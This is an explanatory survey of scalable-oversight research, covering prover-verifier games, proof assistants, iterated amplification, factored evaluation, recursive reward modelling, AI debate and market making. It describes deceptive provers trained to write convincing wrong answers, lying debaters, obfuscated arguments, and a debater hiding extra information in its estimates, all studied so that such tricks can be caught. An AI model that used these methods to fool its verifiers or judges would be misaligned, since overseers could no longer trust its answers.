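A prover-verifier game changes how a model writes its answer, whereas critics leave the answer as it is. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the game in 2021 and tried it on toy problems.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and school mathematics. They first trained a model without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times over and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve,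 where a judge is most needed.

The game is meant to achieve two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness requires training against a prover that tries to fool the verifier, so the team trained a single model to play both a helpful and a deceptive role, with separate instructions for each. In the deceptive role, it had to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

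Each round had two phases. In the first, the verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learned to score the correct ones higher. In the opening round, these solutions all came from a prover that had not yet played the game. In the second phase, the verifier stayed fixed while the prover trained against it by reinforcement learning, assigned at random to a helpful or deceptive role for each problem. The phase ended when wrong solutions from the deceptive role scored as high as correct ones from the helpful role, so the verifier could no longer tell them apart. The next round began with fresh copies of both models. Only the solutions carried over, so the new verifier could learn from the ones that had fooled the old one.

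The prover's reward depended on how far a solution's score exceeded the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. Suppose the average is 1 and a solution scores 3. In the helpful role, the prover earns 2 if the answer is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. In the deceptive role, it earns 2 if the answer is wrong and loses 2 if it is correct. In either role, the prover loses 1 for any solution at or below the average, whether or not the answer is correct. The prover therefore gains only from solutions that convince the verifier.

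The team also tried a reward that put the role first, with a fixed penalty for any answer that did not fit it, but this worked less well. Helpful and deceptive solutions were still easy to tell apart by style, and the team suspects that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

Kirchner's team proved that an ideal version of the game produces both properties. The verifier commits to its scoring first, and the prover then gives the best response in each role. If any wrong solution could still score above zero, the deceptive prover would switch to it, so no such solution exists when the outcome is stable and the verifier makes no errors. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that both sides find their best strategies. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works in practice.

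### What people could check, and what it cost

The deceptive prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. An early wrong solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The model divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25, so it bought 4 gallons and charged each flatmate $100. Its only mistake was the division, which should give 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough and each flatmate should pay $75.

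The verifiers became harder to fool. When the team trained new deceptive provers to attack them, the provers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. In the main experiment, training the verifier took a thousandth of the computation used to train the prover.

The human test used 75 paid evaluators, who gave almost 16,000 verdicts with 45 seconds for each solution. They had played no part in the training, yet they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as those from the model before training, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. People's accuracy in judging the deceptive prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

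The helpful prover wrote readable solutions but solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. The team calls this difference a legibility tax. The experiment may overstate the tax, because the prover had to use one text both to work out the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes separating the two jobs: a solver trains only for correctness, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. The rewritten argument must be sound, but it need not show how the solver found the answer.

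A more serious weakness is that the training used the correct answer to every problem, both to teach the verifier and to reward the prover. This training is impossible where people cannot tell which answers are correct. Kirchner's team hopes that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions to other problems, but the experiment covered only school mathematics. The evaluators could have solved most such problems themselves with more time, so the test shows that the method helps people who are short of time, but not that it helps people who lack the necessary knowledge.

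The capability gap between prover and verifier also mattered. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Better training settings might fix both problems, but a very weak verifier may be unable to follow the argument. People facing a far more capable model could be in the same position.

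### When a machine checks the proof

A trained verifier can always have weaknesses that a prover learns to exploit. One alternative is to replace it with an ordinary algorithm whose behaviour is fully specified. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Chen and co-authors that does this for a single prover. The task is expressed as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgement. An algorithm checks the prover's claim about the result and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim, even if the prover is dishonest. The guarantee defines correctness by the person's judgements, so it does not protect against the person's mistakes.

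Mathematics can go further and remove human judgement from the checking altogether. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the stated assumptions and earlier steps. Because it checks them all, neither a persuasive style nor length can hide a fault, and the person does not need to understand the proof. In the terms Zhang's team uses for interactive proofs, the chance that a false claim passes the check drops to zero, as long as the proof assistant has no bugs.

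The person does need to understand what has been proved. As Zhang and colleagues note, the formal theorem may not match the informal claim. Suppose someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the claim is formalized as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, with q − p at most 2." This version doesn't require p and q to be different, which is easy to miss. Taking the same prime twice gives a difference of 0, so the theorem follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof assistant would correctly accept the proof, but the original question about pairs would still be unanswered.

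The judge therefore has to read the formal statement, every definition it relies on, and any assumption the proof adds. In the example, this is one line, and testing it on a small case exposes the mistake. In a research paper, the definitions can run to many pages, and checking them may take a specialist. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, and earns reward whenever the proof assistant accepts the proof, training could favour statements that are easier to prove than what the person meant.

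Programs raise the same difficulty. A formal proof could show that the cinema program prints YES exactly when the clerk can serve everyone, but someone has to define "can serve everyone". If the definition leaves out the requirement to serve people in order, a program can satisfy it while wrongly printing YES for the queue 50, 25, because the definition lets the clerk serve the second customer first. In the real queue, the first customer pays with a 50-rouble note while the till is empty, so the clerk can't give change. Nobody has a formal statement about the effect of a minimum wage on jobs that a proof could start from.

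## Iterated amplification and breaking questions into parts

Iterated amplification is a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or judge unaided. A person answers hard questions by combining the model's answers to easier ones, and the model then learns to give the combined answers directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Nobody has a formal definition of a good system, and it takes about ten years to find out how well one works, so the city could ask a model which design is better but could not check the answer. It could instead ask narrower questions, such as what comparable projects cost or how often each system would break down.

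### The training loop

The method uses a person, H, and a model, X. To answer a question, H thinks of a useful subquestion, gives it to a copy of X and reads the reply. After doing this a fixed number of times, H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and the copies of X. If the question is about a hundred-page document, H can look at small parts when needed instead of reading it all.

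X learns to predict the team's answers. This takes far more answers than a person has time to produce, so a second model, H', learns to imitate H. It needs much less data than X because it only has to choose subquestions and combine replies. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. H' trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
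3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from the third process.

X's training target keeps changing because the team X imitates includes copies of X. When X improves, the team improves too, and the team's answers are again a little better than X's own. H' also has to keep learning, because H responds to X's replies, which keep changing.

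Nobody supplies correct answers at any stage. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies. For the transport system, this standard includes value judgements, such as how much risk the city should accept.

### One question, two rounds

A smaller version of one of the paper's test tasks shows how this works. Eight people pass a parcel around, and a table lists who each person passes it to. Person 1 passes it to person 4, 4 passes it to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The question is who holds the parcel after four passes if it starts with person 1. H has time for only two steps per question, and each step is either looking up one pass in the table or asking X something.

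In the first round, X guesses at random. When the question is about two passes from person 1, H looks up 1 → 4 and 4 → 7 and answers 7 without needing X. When the question is about four passes, H splits it into two halves and asks X who has the parcel after the first two. X might answer 3, and H's answer is then probably wrong. The wrong answers follow no pattern, so in this round X mainly learns to answer questions about two passes.

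In the second round, H asks X about two passes from person 1 and gets 7, then asks about two passes from person 7 and gets 5. H correctly answers 5. Neither could have done this alone, since X could only handle two passes and H had only two steps. X now trains on answers about four passes, so H and X together can handle eight in the next round.

In the real experiment, the tables had up to 64 entries and the questions involved up to 63 passes. Training used new random tables throughout, so X couldn't memorise the answers and had to learn a procedure that works on any table. Training also ran continuously rather than in separate rounds.

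### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

If X imitated the team perfectly, it would give the answer H would give after consulting copies of H, who had each consulted further copies, and so on. In 2016, Paul Christiano named this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each copy asks three subquestions and the tree of copies has ten levels below the top, one answer takes 88,573 copies of H. Each copy sees only its own question and the replies to its subquestions. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

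A real X only approximates HCH. It is trained on only the question and the final answer, not the tree, so it may reach the answer in a different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this important, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But someone who asks the trained X a question gets an answer without any small steps to check, and would have to split the question up again to see them.

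### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. One was the parcel problem. In the others, X had to evaluate a variable from a chain of definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of the tree that contains a given point. A hand-written program acted as H. It split each question by a fixed rule and always got correct replies to its most basic look-ups.

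X learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained directly on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task. X also trained on a very large number of answers, but H' and X generated these themselves, so amplification saves the expert's time.

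The experiment shows that the loop can work without ground truth, even though X starts with random answers and its target keeps moving. It is much weaker evidence about real questions, because the program could always split the questions it was given. The paper states that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". For the method to work on real questions, people must be able to judge each small step, the parts must be solvable separately, and mistakes must not compound as the answers are combined.

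### People who judge one small step each

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting the work into small, mostly self-contained pieces. Ought (2018) called this factored cognition, and people can supervise each piece without knowing the wider context.

At first, participants used this method to produce answers, but any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives this as one reason for switching to factored evaluation, in which experts supply the answers and participants split up only the work of judging them. Another reason was that judging an answer is often easier than producing it.

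In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts had correctly described a music critic's opinion of an album. Both experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and another judge had to choose between their answers in the same way. The experts could not misquote the review.

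Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Participants did not discover good questioning strategies just by playing, and skilled people still made avoidable mistakes. The trees of questions also grew too large again. One reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and its top-level question was still unanswered after more than two months.

Ought (2020) then tried much smaller trees, built in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence. At least four people judged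 each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With full trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, so this figure probably overstates how well the method would do on new reviews. With the median judgement and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy was 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

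The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did, so a judge who saw only the quotations had little chance of recognising that the claim was false.

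Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Ought suggested letting this expert object in words, which might fix this problem but would help less in the activists example, where the evidence was spread across the whole review.

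### Parts that depend on each other

A novel is a harder test, because the meaning of one passage can depend on a passage three hundred pages away. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books averaging over 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed rule cut each book into sections. The models summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. They were also given summaries of earlier parts.

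People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. They judged each summary only against the section of the book or the lower-level summaries it was made from, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Wu's team estimated that training data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Each wrote a summary and rated the others. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

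Some mistakes came from how the text was split. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the section did not, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues think that a model that learned how to split the text, instead of following a fixed rule, might avoid some of these errors. They are less hopeful about cases where love or resentment builds slowly, because each detail is too minor to be included in a chapter summary even though the details together form a main theme of the book.

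Today's models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it cut into pieces. But the people who check the models' summaries still don't have time to read every book, and if they rely on summaries of a book's parts, they will miss anything those summaries leave out.

Scientific papers are easier to split, because the answer to a question is often in a few paragraphs. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Elicit answered questions about a paper by finding the most relevant paragraph and answering from that. The team looked for the step that caused wrong answers, split it further or improved it in another way, and tested again.

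| Task | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

Splitting the questions produced only part of these large gains. On the treatment question, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70%. On the first placebo question, a simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time, though it was useless for describing the placebo. The team had also designed a split that followed its own reasoning, listing the groups in the trial and asking whether one received a placebo, but this contributed almost nothing. The improvement came from asking about each paragraph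 separately and combining the replies.

The developers also had the correct answers throughout and used them to find the failing steps. The study is good evidence that splitting helps a model find information in a long text, but it does not test whether splitting helps people judge answers when they have no correct answers to check against.

### How mistakes grow in a tree

In Wu's experiment, summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final one. If each person in a tree asks three subquestions and makes a mistake 1% of the time, and one mistake anywhere makes the final answer wrong, then the chance of a wrong answer rises quickly as levels are added.

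The obvious remedy is to have three people do every step and take a majority vote, much as Ought proposed. The table shows the chance of a correct final answer with and without voting. In the last column, half of each person's mistakes are shared by all three.

| Levels below the top | Questions in the tree | No voting | Voting, independent mistakes | Voting, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
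| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 99% | 82% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 96% | 54% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 90% | 16% |

Voting works very well if mistakes are independent and poorly if they aren't, and copies of the same model are likely to be wrong about the same things.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake makes the final answer wrong. Someone who gets three cost estimates, one of them a hundred times higher than the others, will ask again. The program in Christiano's experiments had some similar protection against mistakes. To find the first step of a shortest route, it sometimes got two suggestions, checked that each was possible and kept the one that seemed closer to the destination. When replies contradicted each other, it could return a question mark instead of a guess. In the parcel task, accuracy dropped only slightly from one level of difficulty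 to the next.

However, an answer can be wrong even when all its parts are right. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ofir Press and co-authors, in which a language model got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly. The gap narrowed when the model reasoned step by step. In amplification, H combines the replies during the first process, but H' combines them for most of the training data and could make such errors on a large scale.

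### Splitting up the evaluation instead

Recursive reward modelling also trains models in stages, but the person splits up the evaluation of the work rather than the work itself. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People first use RLHF to train a model, A1, on a task they can judge without help. A1 then helps them judge the work of a second model, A2, on a harder task, A2 helps them judge A3, and so on.

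The main example is a model that writes a fantasy novel. Judging every draft in full would take a person far too long, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them well enough to train the assistants. The person reads the assistants' reports and rates the novel, and the rating becomes the reward for the model that wrote it.

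In Christiano's experiments, X learned by imitating the team's answers, so training aimed only to make it as good as the team. The novelist is trained for reward, so it can write something that neither the person nor the assistants would have thought of, provided they can recognise that it is good. But it can also exploit anything the evaluation leaves out. If no assistant checks whether the ending follows from the plot, the novelist isn't rewarded for making sure that it does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* therefore requires the split to cover every aspect of the task, and suggests having one model propose the split and another look for what is missing.

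The two methods overlap in practice. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use the team's judgement as a reward, and Wu and colleagues saw their book summaries as a form of both methods. Mistakes can also grow in both, because a flawed assistant can lead people to reward the wrong behaviour in the next model. The 2018 proposal leaves open whether such mistakes would build up or the training could be designed to correct them.

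### Can insight be split up?

Some problems depend on a single idea, and it is hard to see how a team could reach it in small steps. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Cutting the board into quarters doesn't help, because a domino can lie across a cut. Looking at the colours solves the problem. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain, and the dominoes can't cover them. Counting the squares of each colour is an easy subquestion, but anyone who thinks to ask it has already had the idea.

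Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question only has to help "at all", even if it is inefficient. If a team of copies of X does 10% better than one copy, X can learn from the team, and the next team will be better again. Copies can also work one after another, each building on what the last one did. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate because they have no office politics or conflicting interests.

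This reply makes the assumption weaker, but not as weak as it sounds, because X never copies the team perfectly. The team's advantage has to be larger than the accuracy lost in copying. If teamwork adds two percentage points of accuracy and copying loses three, X gets worse. On the chessboard problem, a hundred copies that all try to place dominoes may also do no better than one.

A better reply is that somebody has to have the idea, but it doesn't have to come from splitting the question. X might think of the colours, and H would then only have to check the argument, which is easy to split into parts. A child can confirm that a domino covers one square of each colour, that opposite corners are the same colour, and that 32 minus 2 is 30. This is a reason to use decomposition to judge answers, as Ought did from 2019 and as recursive reward modelling does.

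Some good answers don't split neatly into checkable steps. Ought found that two paragraphs of description in a review could show that a film was avant-garde, even though no short quotation proved it. An argument that does consist of small steps can still be obfuscated, meaning that one step is false but nobody can find it in reasonable time. Amplification is as vulnerable to obfuscated arguments as debate is.

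## The debate game proposed in 2018

In debate, an opponent has to think of the right subquestions, a task that amplification leaves to a person. The opponent has a reason to look for them, because whoever finds the weak point in the other side's answer wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) write in *AI safety via debate* that they found the game while trying to understand amplification better.

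Two models, Alice and Bob, receive a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither model gains by leaving the other's false claim unchallenged.

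One network can play both sides, so that the debaters stay equally skilled, as in the programs that learned Go by playing against themselves. A reward model can replace human judges in most of the training debates.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar's statements have to fit every fact the judge can check, so the opponent needs to find only one fact that contradicts them. The rules add to this advantage by letting a debater win by exposing a single flaw, whereas in ordinary debating contests a speaker loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

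The single-flaw rule works poorly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because the opponent can always attack the weakest. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence.

If the claim holds, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither player has to lie, because a debater who thinks the opponent's answer is right can give the same answer. Whether the claim holds depends on the judge and the subject, and Irving and colleagues treat it as a question to be tested by experiment.

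### Narrowing a disagreement to one number

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure of Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, so feeling sure is a poor reason to end the debate. It should end when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

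The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything in favour of each place. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali beats Alaska.

Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how a large disagreement shrinks. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a thousand. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks out a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

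| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,004 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,006 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,007 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, Alice has to claim that 1,007 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 19 × 53, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden her mistake elsewhere, but Bob would have traced it to another number. If she had counted correctly, Bob could only have pointed to correct halves, and would have lost. A range a million times longer would need only about twenty more splits.

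### What an opponent adds to an adviser

To see how far this method could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a program takes n² steps for a question of length n, doubling the length quadruples the number of steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single symbol doubles the number, and the program soon becomes too slow to use.

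P is the class of problems that such a judge can solve alone, like adding up a list of numbers. NP is the class in which one adviser can prove a "yes" answer to the judge. An example is whether any numbers in a list of 60 add up to exactly a million. There are more than a quintillion selections to try, but if one works, an adviser can name it and the judge only has to add it up.

A single adviser is not enough when a claim covers too many cases for the judge to check. In the cinema clerk example, the question might be whether any program of at most ten lines gives the right answer within a second for every queue of up to 100 people. Alice can produce a program, but she can't take the judge through every queue, because there are more than 3¹⁰⁰ of them. Bob can name a queue on which the program fails, and the judge can run the program on that queue. If Bob is a perfect player and can't name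 one, the program works.

Each extra turn lets the debaters settle questions with another layer of this kind. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, they can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include counting primes and deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. For Go, the debaters play the game out, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

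Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP and P, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a model on people's own answers, and NP to rewarding a model for answers that people approve. Amplification also reaches PSPACE in theory.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may need an exponential number of steps, and that a debater who can't carry them out may fail to find the flaw in a false argument.

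It also assumes optimal play. In the prime debate, the judge tests one number out of 1,024. If that number is prime, the judge accepts Alice's total without having checked the rest. This is reasonable only if Bob would have led the judge to any error in that total. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that the answer is right if the players are optimal, but the judge can't necessarily verify it.

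Training may not produce optimal players. Irving and colleagues worry that it could go in cycles. If both debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to practise on and could forget how to expose them, so a debater that starts lying again would win.

The judge must also be right about the last point in dispute. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Bob's case may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The judge may also lack the knowledge to assess the last point. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the last point is whether one line of advanced algebra follows from three others. Someone who doesn't know the terms might still see that it follows, just as anyone can see that if all blims are gleps and Tom is a blim, then Tom is a glep. They admit this will leave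 readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

As a partial solution, "AI safety via debate" suggests rewarding a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled within the limit. An honest admission of ignorance does little harm compared with a successful lie, which could do a great deal.

Irving and colleagues call their argument from complexity classes an analogy, and the classes are an imperfect guide to what people can do. A reader commenting on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that people can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P, yet can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. The classes describe how work grows with the length of a question, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience.

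### Guessing a digit from a few pixels

The only measured experiment in the 2018 proposal used images instead of words, taken from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to guess a digit from either four or six inked pixels chosen at random.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels. They couldn't fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. Each debater was a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and used the judge to score them.

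| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar free to change digit | With debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the judge chooses between two digits in each game instead of ten. Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. The honest debater therefore had to beat every wrong digit, just as the right digit has to score highest when the judge chooses among all ten.

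Requiring the liar to commit to a digit first made a large difference, because a liar who hasn't committed can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels suit. Alice similarly has to stand by her total in the prime debate.

The liar succeeded mostly with 8s and 9s, such as by passing off a 5 as an 8. To refute this, the honest debater would want to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed only inked pixels. So the honest debater could lose even with complete knowledge of the image, because it could not show the judge the decisive fact.

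These results show that opponents can choose a few facts that are far more informative than random ones. They don't show whether trained players would do as well, since the search had full access to the judge, or whether the advantage would hold in verbal arguments.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the judge must decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, and each may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent another explanation, and eventually they disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, but they reported no formal results.

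### How few bits the judge has to read

Even in the prime debate, the judge has to check Alice's addition at every split. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate a judge needs to read. They consider yes-or-no problems whose input is a string of n bits (zeros and ones). A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, counting both the input and the debate, under rules that let the honest side always force the right verdict. The debaters may write as much as they like, because only the bits the judge reads count.

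Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice, who claims that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice wrote 1 for its output. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the three bits Alice wrote for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits.

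For a circuit with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates, Alice writes more than a million bits and the judge reads 23. Bob might name gate 700,001, which should output 1 if both its inputs are 1. If Alice wrote 1 for each input and 0 for the output, Bob wins. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a thousand times larger, the judge reads only 33 bits.

The same method can shorten any debate that has a polynomial-time judge. After the debate, Alice writes out the whole computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one wrong step. If the computation needs n³ gates, the judge reads 3 log(n) + 3 bits, because the logarithm of n³ is 3 log(n). For any other power of n, the number of bits is still at most a constant multiple of log(n), written O(log n).

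Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that an ordinary debate of polynomial length could decide any problem that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits. The problems that need only O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the judge consult notes of polynomial length that depend only on the length of the input.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so k must be at least log₂(n). For an input of a million bits this gives about 20, the figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote for a problem of any complexity. That figure is a little optimistic because it is the lower limit. By their method, a judge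 whose computation needs n³ gates would read about 63 bits, which is still very few.

The number of bits a judge reads does not measure how long the judge takes to understand them. The judge in the theorem knows the whole circuit, so the number of a gate is enough to show what to check. Someone judging the forty-page argument about the minimum wage has no such circuit. If Bob objects to one sentence on page 31, the verdict on whether it follows is a single bit, but to reach it the judge might have to learn what a control group is and read ten pages to find out which one the sentence refers to.

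Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can also choose which true things the judge reads. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a debate in which Alice estimates the probability of each step in a computation, and loses a challenge only if her estimate is off by more than a set tolerance. She can push her estimates slightly up or down without losing, and the pattern can carry information about a question nobody asked. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a mathematical result, with no human judges, but a debater using words would have similar freedom. Given ten sound arguments for a bank loan, the debater could pick the three that also make the judge distrust a rival bank.

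### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a variant of debate without two opposing sides. One model, M, predicts what the judge will believe at the end. A second model, Adv, writes an argument meant to move M's prediction as far as possible. M predicts again after reading the argument, Adv writes another, and this repeats until the prediction stops changing. The judge then reads the arguments and states a belief. M's reward depends on how well it predicted that belief, and Adv's on how far each argument moved M's prediction. After training, the developer keeps M and discards Adv.

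Suppose the question is whether the cinema program is correct, and M predicts that the judge will end up 70% confident that it is. Adv points out that one part of the program ignores 50-rouble notes, and M lowers its prediction to 20%. Adv then shows that another part handles them, and M raises its prediction to 75%. With enough training, M should start near 75%, leaving Adv nothing to gain. The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen. M sets the price, and Adv is a trader who profits by moving it. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would change the judge's mind.

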